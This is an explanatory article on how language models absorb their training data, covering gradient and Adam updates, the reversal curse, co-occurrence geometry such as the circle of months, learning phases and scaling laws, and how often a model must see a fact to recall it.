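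Domingos's sum is still a useful way to think about where a prediction comes from. Apart from the random starting weights, every contribution comes from a training example, and its size depends on the error at the time and on the kernel. Estimating these contributions for a real model is a separate problem, which researchers approach with influence functions.

### What Adam and the order of the data change

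So far each step has followed the gradient directly. Developers mostly use variants of gradient descent, of which Adam is the best known. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average s of their squares, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√s + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average m carries over part of the gradients from earlier batches, so a step does not depend only on the examples in the current batch. Dividing by √s evens out the step sizes. A weight that usually has tiny gradients takes a relatively large step when a bigger one arrives, which can matter for rare words.

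Adam also changes how much training on one context affects another. Suppose the training context's hidden vector h is (0.995, 0.1) and another context's is (0, 1). Their inner product is 0.1, so a plain gradient step on "blue" changes the word's logit in the other context by only a tenth as much as in the training context. Adam's first step, after its standard correction for starting the averages at zero, moves both weights in the "blue" row by about η, regardless of the size of their gradients. The logit then rises by about 1.095η in the training context and η in the other, so almost all of the effect carries over. Later steps are less extreme because the averages cover more examples.

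In the toy corpus, Adam does not change the best prediction, because the average gradient is still zero only when the predictions match the data frequencies. In a large network, many settings of the weights can fit the training data about equally well, and the optimiser can affect which one training reaches. Ren's analysis covers plain gradient steps without momentum. Domingos thought that his theorem probably extends to other variants of gradient descent, but did not prove it.

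The order of the examples matters because each step starts from the weights the previous step left. In the toy example, with all three words starting at one third and a learning rate of 0.5, a "blue" sentence followed by a "grey" one gives "blue" a probability of 0.363 and "grey" 0.397. In the opposite order, the two numbers swap. The later word ends with the higher probability because its step begins with a larger error and undoes part of the earlier step. If both sentences are in the same batch, both words end at 0.360.

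With a learning rate of 0.05, the gap between the two logits is about a hundred times smaller, so the order of two neighbouring batches hardly matters. Order matters more when one kind of text is concentrated in one stage of training. Text seen near the end has less training after it to undo its effects, but each example also has a smaller effect if the learning rate has fallen by then. The kernel also changes during training, so the same document can affect different contexts late in training than it would have early on.

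### What an update leaves out

A gradient step makes the tokens in a sentence more probable given the tokens before them. It does not store the sentence as a fact that the model can use in either direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how large this difference can be in *The Reversal Curse*, where they fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people, each in 30 paraphrases. Some facts gave the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others gave the description first.

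| Order in the training data | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, when given a description, the fine-tuned models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the data. This held for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Adding other facts in both orders, using more data, and turning the facts into questions and answers all failed to help.

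The gradient explains why. Take the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When the model predicts the title, the name is in its context, so the gradient step raises the logits of the title's tokens in contexts like "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of". The title has not yet appeared when the model predicts the name, so the loss never measures how well the model predicts the name from the title. The step on the title also slightly lowers the logit of "Uriah", as it does for every other token that did not come next.

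The reverse improves only if the kernel has a positive entry linking the title's logit after the name to the name's logit after the title. When training changes only the output matrix, this entry is zero. Deeper layers can make it positive, but reducing the loss on this sentence does not push them to do so. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" for this reason. They add that a model could in principle learn from other text to store facts symmetrically, but the models they tested had not.

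When the sentence was in the prompt, the models could reverse such facts easily, because attention can find the name in the context. So the failure comes from what training stores in the weights, not from an inability to reverse a statement.

The same problem seems to occur with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid some questions about private individuals. Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

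Changing the training task helps much more than making the model larger. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in blanks and can use the text on both sides. On one reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A new fine-tuning method called BICO raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept next-token prediction but trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order. They left names and other chosen phrases intact so that the model would still learn them as units. In the reversed copy, the title comes before the name, so the loss rewards predicting the name from the title. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount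 of computation. When both used the same data, which meant about twice the training for the reversed method, they also did better on standard tasks.

These experiments are from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now old. A newer model may well answer the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but that would not show that the reversal curse is gone, because the model's corpus may now contain the fact in both orders, or search may put the missing sentence into the context. A fair test of a new model therefore needs invented facts, like those Berglund and colleagues used, so that researchers can control their order in the training data. Golovneva and colleagues argue that more data alone cannot solve the problem, because even a corpus of trillions of tokens contains many rare facts, which may appear in only one order.

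## How do word counts in the corpus become weight matrices?

Each gradient step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed, so after thousands of steps nobody can write the weights as a simple formula. Early in training, though, the model still gives all words nearly the same probability, so each step is almost identical to the last and the steps add up. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves that at this stage the weights of a simplified transformer are close to tables of word counts, or to products of such tables.

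The paper's transformer has attention but no feed-forward layers, and its hidden vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The vector for "red" initially has a one in the entry for "red" and zeros elsewhere. All the weights start at or very near zero, and each training step uses the whole corpus.

### The bigram table

At the first step, the value matrices, which determine what attention adds to the hidden vector, are still zero. The hidden vector therefore only identifies the current word, and every possible next word has a probability of 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Averaging the update −η(p − y)hᵀ over the corpus gives an output matrix of ηB. For a current word i and a next word j, the entry of B is

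B(i, j) = P(i) × [P(j | i) − 1/V].

P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(j | i) is how often j comes right after i. B is thus a table of bigram frequencies, centred so that each row adds up to zero.

The toy corpus has six words, and "is" is the current word in a third of the predictions. The entry for "is" and "blue" is therefore 1/3 × (0.7 − 1/6), or 0.178. The entry is 0.011 for "grey", −0.022 for "green", and −0.056 for each of the three words that never follow "is". With a learning rate of 0.5, one step gives "blue" a logit of 0.089 after "is".

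Im and colleagues computed the same table for TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The row for "red" has high values for things that stories describe as red, such as "truck", "ball" and "dress".

### Context and interchangeability

The value and attention matrices also depend on words further back. The context table, Φ, records which words tend to come anywhere before a given word. In "the pond had a fish", "pond" is one of the four words before "fish", so this sentence contributes 1/4 to the entry for "fish" and "pond". Averaging such contributions over the corpus and centring the columns gives Φ. "Pond" counts the same whether it comes ten words before "fish" or right before it. In TinyStories, the words most associated with "fish" include "pond", "lake" and "boat".

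Multiplying the transpose of the bigram table by the table itself, BᵀB, gives a third table, which measures how interchangeable two words are. The entry for a pair of words is high when both tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, the entries are high for "happy" with "sad" and "excited", and for "they" with "she" and "he".

The theorem combines these tables as follows.

| Weights | Approximate value after s steps | First step that changes them |
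|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | sη B | 1 |
| Value matrices | ½s(s − 1)η² ΦᵀBᵀ | 2 |
| Attention matrices | about (s⁴/8)η⁴ Q, for large s | 3 |

Suppose "pond" is in the context and attention gives it some weight. The value matrix and then the output matrix act on "pond", so its effect on the logits is proportional to ΦᵀBᵀB. Φᵀ maps "pond" to words that tend to come after it, such as "fish", and BᵀB maps "fish" to words interchangeable with it, perhaps "frog". "Pond" therefore also raises the logit of "frog", even if no story in the corpus mentions a frog after a pond. The weights contain only counts of pairs, but multiplying these matrices lets the model generalise to pairs that never occurred.

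The attention matrices determine how much weight each earlier word gets. In their table, Q, the entry for a current word and an earlier word is high if, by the route just described, the earlier word helped predict the next word more than the rest of the context did. If "a" often comes just before "fish" in stories about ponds, the attention from "a" to "pond" grows. The formulas are the same for every layer, so the layers start out alike and specialise later.

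### Why the output matrix moves first

Backpropagation multiplies the prediction error by the output matrix, which is zero at the first step, so no error reaches the value matrices and they do not change. After the first step the output matrix is ηB, and the value matrices start to change. The attention matrices start to change one step later, because redistributing attention has no effect while the value matrices turn every word into a zero vector.

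The matrices that start growing later also grow more slowly at first. After many small steps with sη = 0.02, the coefficients in the table are 0.02 for the output matrix, 0.0002 for the value matrices and 0.00000002 for the attention matrices.

Im and colleagues tested how much each component matters in a three-layer model trained on TinyStories. The intact model had a loss of 5.349. They then took one weight matrix at a time and removed the component that matches its formula. Removing the bigram component from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.287, which is worse than the 8.006 from guessing uniformly over the model's 3,000 words. Removing the matching component from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from an attention matrix raised the loss to at most 5.361.

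Real transformers show a similar delay in attention. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) studied three models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights. The models come from Pythia, an open family with published checkpoints from throughout training. For the 1,000 most common tokens, they replaced the output of every attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) with an average that depends only on which tokens are in the context, not on their order.

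Up to about step 100, this replacement left the loss almost unchanged, even though the loss fell by more than three nats during those steps. The average attention patterns hardly changed before about step 128. Until then, the attention a token received depended mainly on how often it occurred, as expected from random starting weights. So the early learning took place in the embeddings, value matrices and feed-forward parts.

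### How long the formulas hold

The theorem guarantees the formulas only while sη, the number of training steps times the learning rate, is below both 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L), where T is the context length and L is the number of layers. For three layers and 200 tokens, the limit is 0.028, which allows five steps at a learning rate of 0.005.

In their experiments, Im and colleagues went much further, training for 3,200 steps, or 100 passes through 65,536 stories in batches of 2,048. They compared the learned weights with the formulas using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of numbers are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for all three kinds of weights. At a rate of 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

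The result at the lower rate is limited evidence for the formulas, because the model learned so little that it had few chances to depart from them. If a word makes up 1% of the text and another word follows it 10% of the time, their entry in B is about 0.001. According to the formula, 3,200 steps at a rate of 0.005 then change the logit by only 0.016. The higher rate is a better test because the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, though at that loss the model is still about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 210 words.

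Im and colleagues also compared their formulas with Pythia-1.4B. Its weights can't be read as word tables, because it has feed-forward parts and its hidden vectors have far fewer entries than its vocabulary has tokens. So they ran the model on single tokens and measured how similar it made each pair of tokens at each layer. They compared these similarities with the ones the formulas give for 100,000 samples of web text.

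Early in training, the agreement was very strong for the hidden vectors in every layer and for attention in every layer but the first. It later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. This suggests that the theory describes real models reasonably well early in training. But two models can agree on which words are similar and still make quite different predictions, and Im and colleagues say that these features have only a small effect on the text a model produces.

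### Word vectors as factorised co-occurrence

Researchers can describe the representations that a simpler kind of model, word2vec, has at the end of training. Word2vec is an older method without attention that gives each word one vector, which is the same in every sentence. It trains these vectors so that words that often occur near each other have large inner products.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a table M of normalised co-occurrence. If P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, the entry is

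M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

This is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they occur together more often, and always between −2 and 2. An entry of 0.4, for example, means that they occur together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts. The entry is close to log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))], which linguists have long used under the name pointwise mutual information.

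Training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing vectors w so that the inner product of w(i) and w(j) is as close as possible to M(i, j) for all pairs of words. An eigenvector of M is a vector that M simply multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. To get word vectors with d entries, we take the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. A word's vector consists of that word's entries in these d scaled eigenvectors. Large eigenvalues belong to patterns that many pairs of words share, so vectors with few entries keep the broad patterns and drop the details.

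### Why the months form a circle

Researchers had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in the text. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March occur together about as often as June and August.

An example with four seasons shows how a circle follows. Suppose M has an entry of 1 for each season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones.

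| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.9, but it has the same value for every season, so centring the vectors on their average removes it. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 0.9. The same is true of (0, 1, 0, −1). The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.3.

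Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates.

| Season | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.671 | 0 | 0.274 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.671 | −0.274 |
| Summer | −0.671 | 0 | 0.274 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.671 | −0.274 |

In the first two coordinates, the seasons lie at the corners of a square, in calendar order. The third coordinate raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the square into a saddle.

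With twelve months, the leading pair of eigenvectors is a cosine and a sine wave that each complete one cycle per year, so the months lie on a circle. Further pairs complete two cycles, three cycles and so on, with decreasing eigenvalues. The shift symmetry alone guarantees these waves, but the slowest comes first only because nearby months occur together more often than distant ones. If opposite seasons had an entry of 0.8 and neighbouring seasons 0.1, the leading direction after centring would put winter and summer together at one end and spring and autumn at the other.

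### Years, places and categories

The same theory gives years an open curve instead of a circle, because years do not wrap around. The leading coordinate rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest, so a weighted sum of a year's coordinates gives a good estimate of its date. Including the faster waves makes the estimate more precise. The curve computed from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down there.

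Karkada and colleagues built a table of M for the 48 contiguous US states, making each entry depend only on the distance between two states. Its leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, so a weighted sum of them can also recover latitude and longitude. Word vectors trained on Wikipedia had similar patterns, although the model that produced them used no maps.

These results concern word vectors, but hidden vectors from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B had much the same shapes. Karkada and colleagues took the hidden vectors from prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The shapes did not match perfectly, partly because of the tokeniser. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors. For the states, Karkada and colleagues left out the leading direction because it mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

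A single vector per word can't separate the month "May" from the common verb "may", so "May" lies off the circle of months in the Wikipedia word vectors. In Gemma, it was also off the circle when the prompt was just the month's name, but it was close to its proper place with the longer prompt. Counts of word pairs explain the circle, but they don't explain how the model uses context to tell the month from the verb.

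Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same approach to categories such as "bird" and "animal". They use WordNet, a database that links specific nouns to more general ones, and find that words a few links apart occur together more often than distant ones. They prove that if this pattern holds exactly in a regular tree, the leading eigenvectors separate the main branches first and then the smaller ones. In one set of words about organisms, the first split separates plants from animals, and later splits separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They find the same order in word2vec vectors and in the rows of Gemma 2B's output matrix. A model can therefore learn a hierarchy in its weights without a special mechanism for doing so.

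*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August with the same base-10 addition it uses for ordinary numbers, rather than by moving halfway around the circle of months. A neat geometry therefore does not show how a model calculates with it.

### Removing the link between months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months occur together by removing those co-occurrences, and the circle survived. In the table of counts, they set the entry for every pair of months to the value for unrelated words and left each month's links to all other words unchanged. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited only the table, not the text. The new vectors still placed the months on a circle in the right order, apart from "May", which the researchers excluded.

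This is because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so months with similar neighbours still get similar vectors. To illustrate this with the four seasons, suppose each season has nine other words with the same co-occurrence pattern as its name. The table then has 40 words and 1,600 entries. Setting the 16 entries between season names to zero moves the names only about 9% closer to the centre, and they still form the corners of a square.

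This works only if the vectors have few enough dimensions. Vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros. The vectors in the test had 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they kept the seasonal pattern that many words share and lost most of the edit.

Two smaller tests support this explanation. A table with only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the order was lost.

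The result suggests that deleting the sentences that state an association may not remove it from a model, since other text can supply the same pattern indirectly. Karkada and colleagues did not test this by retraining a language model on edited text. The closest evidence they cite is an earlier experiment on word vectors, which could still complete analogies such as king to queen after researchers had removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair.

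### What happens later in training

Pair counts can't describe everything a trained model does. In the Pythia models, replacing attention with order-free averages began to raise the loss after about step 128, as the models started to use longer patterns. By the end of training, larger models had lower losses than smaller ones, but their losses were quite similar when attention was replaced. So most of a larger model's advantage comes from how it handles particular contexts.

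Co-occurrence can only partly replace attention, even for predicting averages. Adler and colleagues predicted the average hidden vectors of common tokens in each layer of GPT-2. Predictions based on the model's own average attention had a cosine similarity of 0.907 with the true vectors. Replacing that attention with co-occurrence counts gave 0.834, not much better than the 0.797 from ignoring context altogether.

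Theory also gives a reason to expect the geometry of meaning to fade. Suppose each next token is equally common, and a model trains on contexts that occur only once, as most long ones do, until its loss is close to zero. The model should then give the same hidden vector to all contexts with the same next token, and the vectors for different next tokens should be equally far apart, a pattern called neural collapse. "Red circle" would then be no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

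Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with small transformers and three artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of the 800 inputs contains a unique number, a shade such as dark red, and a shape variant such as small circle. The correct output is a single token for the colour and shape together, so the output tokens don't show that a red circle and a red square share a colour.

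After 30 passes through the data, the models nevertheless represented inputs with a shared colour or shape as similar. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards the equal spacing that theory predicts. The largest models showed the strongest early structure and later came closest to equal spacing, so the early structure was not due to a lack of capacity. In the other two languages, which have a simple grammar, similarity by meaning also rose and then fell. But in the one with nested phrases, some of it remained at the end, especially in narrow models.

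The early stage fits the context table well. Each input is unique, but its words recur in other inputs: "dark red" and "light red" both occur before the tokens for red circles, red squares and other red shapes. Training therefore pushes the two shades in similar directions. In line with this, Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a model that has no attention and only adds up word vectors and scales the sum to a fixed length. Without the scaling, the similarity by meaning was permanent.

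It is much less clear whether large language models ever reach the late stage. The artificial languages are tiny, and the models were trained on them thousands of times, whereas pretraining mostly uses fresh text. Real corpora also contain many short contexts with several possible next words, which may help keep similar contexts together. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results carry over to training on fresh data.

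## What does a model learn first, and how often must it see a fact?

Tables of word pairs describe a model's weights only early in training. To follow training further, researchers compare the model's predictions with counts of longer and longer word sequences, called n-grams. The earliest predictions ignore context and match how often each word occurs, so "blue" is about as probable after "the sky is" as anywhere else. The predictions then match the frequencies of word pairs (bigrams), then those of longer n-grams, and finally depend on patterns that n-gram tables don't contain.

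### From single words to longer patterns

*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) found that small models first learned word frequencies, then made roughly bigram predictions, before going beyond both. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) found that the outputs of the Pythia models first approached unigram and bigram distributions, then moved away from them.

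Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for this sequence in 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. To test whether it occurs only in transformers, they trained 18 of these models themselves, six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV do not use standard attention. They trained all three kinds on the same text in the same order.

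The researchers tested the models on about 78,000 words in web sentences that did not occur in the training data. For each word, they compared the log-probability from every checkpoint with the one implied by n-gram counts in the training corpus. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest they tested. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in large models. The timing varied, but the order was always the same. From step 80 on, log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between models of different designs.

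Michaelov and colleagues then predicted the log-probabilities from three simple measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the preceding words. When frequency's influence peaked, these measures explained 86–98% of the variance, depending on the model. The share later dropped, most in the largest Pythia models, but stayed at half or more. In the same period, the larger models began to outscore the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so the unexplained part probably includes much of what makes them useful. Any good predictor of English gives common phrases a high probability, so even a high share does not mean that a model works by looking up n-grams.

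Throughout training, the models favoured more common words over rarer ones with the same 5-gram probability. The researchers describe this as over-predicting common words. Some of it may be reasonable, because many five-word sequences are so rare that their counts are unreliable, and a good predictor would then lean towards common words.

The same order appears for individual tokens. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much context each token needs before a model predicts it nearly as well as it does with the full context. Models learned tokens that need more context later, and this delay kept growing even beyond 256 tokens of context. Sorting the training text does not seem to change the sequence. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), Pythia models went through the same phases whether their text came in random order or in one of three orders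 based on linguistic measures. The ordering changed only how long they spent in each phase.

### Why common, short patterns come first

A training step averages the prediction errors over a batch, so a pattern gets a steady push only if it appears in most batches. At the start of training, every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a probability of 0.00002. If "the" makes up 5% of the text, its average error is 0.00002 − 0.05, or about −0.05, and every batch pushes in the same direction on any weight that raises the probability of "the" in all contexts. Suppose "sky" makes up 0.01% of the text and "is" follows it a fifth of the time. The weights that link only these two words get an average push of 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, which is 2,500 times weaker. Longer n-grams tend to get even weaker pushes, because an n-gram can't be more common than the shorter ones inside it.

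Rare patterns also update the model less regularly. In a batch of two million tokens, "sky is" occurs about 40 times. A five-word phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens appears in only about one batch in five, and the training steps in between can undo part of its effect on the model's weights.

Once the predictions match the word frequencies, the errors for "the" cancel out on average. The gradient then mostly reflects the next most common patterns, starting with bigrams. Adam reduces the disadvantage of rare patterns but does not remove it. If a weight gets a gradient in only one batch in a hundred, plain gradient descent moves it a hundredth as far, on average, as a weight that gets the same gradient in every batch. Adam moves it roughly a tenth as far.

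### Predicting how fast the loss falls

Words that are far apart also depend less on each other, and it takes more text to tell a weak dependence from chance. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used this to predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. Earlier experiments had shown that the loss roughly follows a power law, but no theory could derive the exponent from the text. The new theory needs two properties of the text:

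- The correlation between tokens n positions apart, which falls in proportion to n^(−β).
- The entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens. The part of it that more context could remove falls in proportion to n^(−γ).

With P training tokens, chance fluctuations in the frequency of a pair are about 1/√P in size. A dependence at distance n stands out from them only if n^(−β) is larger, so the model can make use of context up to a distance of about

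n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, what remains is mainly the loss from missing the context beyond it. Putting n* into the entropy formula gives

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β)).

| | TinyStories | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
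| Growth in usable context with ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Fall in the loss above its minimum with ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each corpus, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. They also plotted the loss separately for predictions from n tokens of context, with n = 1, 2, 3 or more. The curves looked quite different but nearly coincided once they divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ.

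The formula has no free parameters, but the researchers had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting cannot give the entropy for long contexts. Models of different designs, including an n-gram model based on counts, gave consistent curves, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Scale is a bigger limitation, because the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens long, and whether the formula holds for trillions of tokens of training text is an open question.

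### The plateau before facts

Facts about particular people are rare patterns, and the words that state them may be far apart. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied how models learn such facts. They used invented people so that they could control how often each fact appeared. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers generated biographies by inserting these details into varied sentence templates, then trained a transformer on them (44 million weights, not counting embeddings). They then measured its loss on the attributes alone, in new sentences about the same people.

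Suppose there are 100 equally common employers. A model that has learned the list but not who works where has a loss of ln 100, or 4.605, when predicting the employer. The models quickly reached the equivalent loss for their data, then stayed near it for a long time before their loss fell as they learned about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With more people in the data, each one appears less often, so the models take longer to learn that the attributes belong to particular names.

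Attention also contributes to the plateau. To learn a person's employer, the model has to connect it to the person's name. If the model gives the name little attention when predicting the employer, backpropagation sends most of the error to other words, so little reaches the weights that could store the fact. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to names rose during the plateau.

To test whether attention was the bottleneck, the researchers saved one model's attention patterns at various stages and imposed them on a new model throughout its training. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns saved after the first model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those from before any training, probably because early attention went to words like "works for", which indicate that an employer comes next but not which one. Because the experiment changed only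 attention, it is much stronger evidence that attention was the bottleneck than the rise in attention alone.

The same attention patterns work for everyone, so a few people who appear often can shorten the plateau for the rest. The researchers varied the frequencies from equal to as unequal as those of words typically are, and found that the plateau was shortest when they were somewhat less unequal than word frequencies. But unequal frequencies also make the model learn more slowly about the rarest people after the plateau. Training first on a subset of the people and then on everyone avoided much of this trade-off and left the model with more facts.

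The variety of the sentences matters as well as their number. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny transformers on 100 artificial facts and placed each fact in one to nine of ten kinds of context. With greater variety, the models learned facts in familiar contexts more slowly. But with too little variety, some models never learned to recall the facts in new contexts, however long they trained.

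### How often a fact must appear

In real text, even counting the exposures is difficult, because an article may call a football team "Buffalo" or just "they". Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, labelled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia and trained 12 models on it, with 170 million to a billion weights. They asked the models questions such as which network a television programme airs on. The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of the number that mention either one and the number of views of their Wikipedia pages. Larger models were better at facts with at least 100 such passages but hardly any better at rarer ones. The models correctly answered up to 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% overall, since most questions concern rare facts.

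Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages on OLMo-7B, an open model with a public corpus. The share of facts the model recalled rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents that mention both subject and answer (correlation 0.93). For each language, they also looked for the number of documents that best separates recalled facts from the rest.

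| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts it classifies correctly | Facts recalled from fewer documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |

The model can recall facts that fall below these thresholds. In Russian, the threshold misclassifies about 335 facts, and the model recalled nearly all of them from fewer than 370 documents each. Frequent exposure was almost always enough for recall in Russian, but often not necessary. The errors in English are of the opposite kind. The model failed to recall roughly 200 facts that appear in 108 documents or more.

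Liu and colleagues think that the model recalled facts that are rare in other languages mostly by way of English, where the same facts are common. Consistent with this, when the model answered questions about these rare facts correctly, its hidden vectors were more similar to those for the English versions than when it answered incorrectly. But many of the correct answers concern continents or religions, and some may be lucky guesses because there are so few possible answers.

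The two studies seem to disagree about when models learn facts. OLMo-7B could recall about 80% of the English facts after 50,000 steps and hardly improved in the next 350,000. The billion-weight Wikipedia model learned more facts in the last 20,000-step interval that Gottesman and colleagues examined than in any earlier one. The studies probably differ because most facts in the OLMo test are well known, while most in the Wikipedia test are obscure.

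The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact therefore varies. For well-known facts in English, a hundred documents is a rough guide for a model like OLMo-7B, but this is a count of documents that contain two names, and many of those documents never state the fact.

### Forgetting between exposures

Training on other text changes the same weights that store a fact, so each exposure has to make up for what the model has lost since the last one. Gottesman and colleagues compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart and found that models both learned and forgot facts at every level of frequency. Among facts with over 1,000 shared passages, 5.2% went from right to wrong. Forgetting was more common for frequent facts than for rare ones, partly because the models had learned more of the frequent facts to begin with. Some of these changes may be close calls between two answers, with little change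 in what the weights store.

Forgetting can be much faster when the new text is all of one kind. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, and recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. At first, the models confidently predicted the wrong attributes for the new people, so the prediction errors were large. Attention patterns barely changed during the collapse, and a small network without attention behaved similarly. This suggests that the forgetting happens in the feed-forward layers, which store most of the facts. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

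A fact that a model can no longer recall may still be in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), fine-tuning on new facts made recall of the old ones collapse, but recall came back with further training on the new facts alone. The old facts must have survived, since the new data could not have taught them again. When the answers for the new facts were chosen differently, recall of the old facts declined steadily instead.

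Forgetting also seems to slow over time. In *FOREVER* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on a series of tasks, and its loss on earlier tasks rose about seven times faster at first than later. *When to Review* (2026) tested a schedule that brings back old examples when the model starts to predict them badly. The schedule restored knowledge that the model had lost while training only on new text. In ordinary pretraining, common facts get such reviews automatically, which may be one reason frequency matters so much.

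### Does frequency cause recall?

All of the evidence from natural text so far is correlational. Models may do better on frequent facts for other reasons, for example because those facts concern famous people whose details are easy to guess. Testing whether frequency itself is the cause requires changing the text and training again.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the training data of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion weights. They picked facts that a model had first learned at a particular checkpoint, went back to the previous checkpoint, and repeated the training in between with some documents replaced. Replacing documents that mention both a fact's subject and its answer lowered accuracy on these facts. In a separate test on other facts, moving such documents earlier in training made the model learn those facts sooner. Accuracy on facts they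 had not targeted hardly changed in either case, so frequency does have a causal effect.

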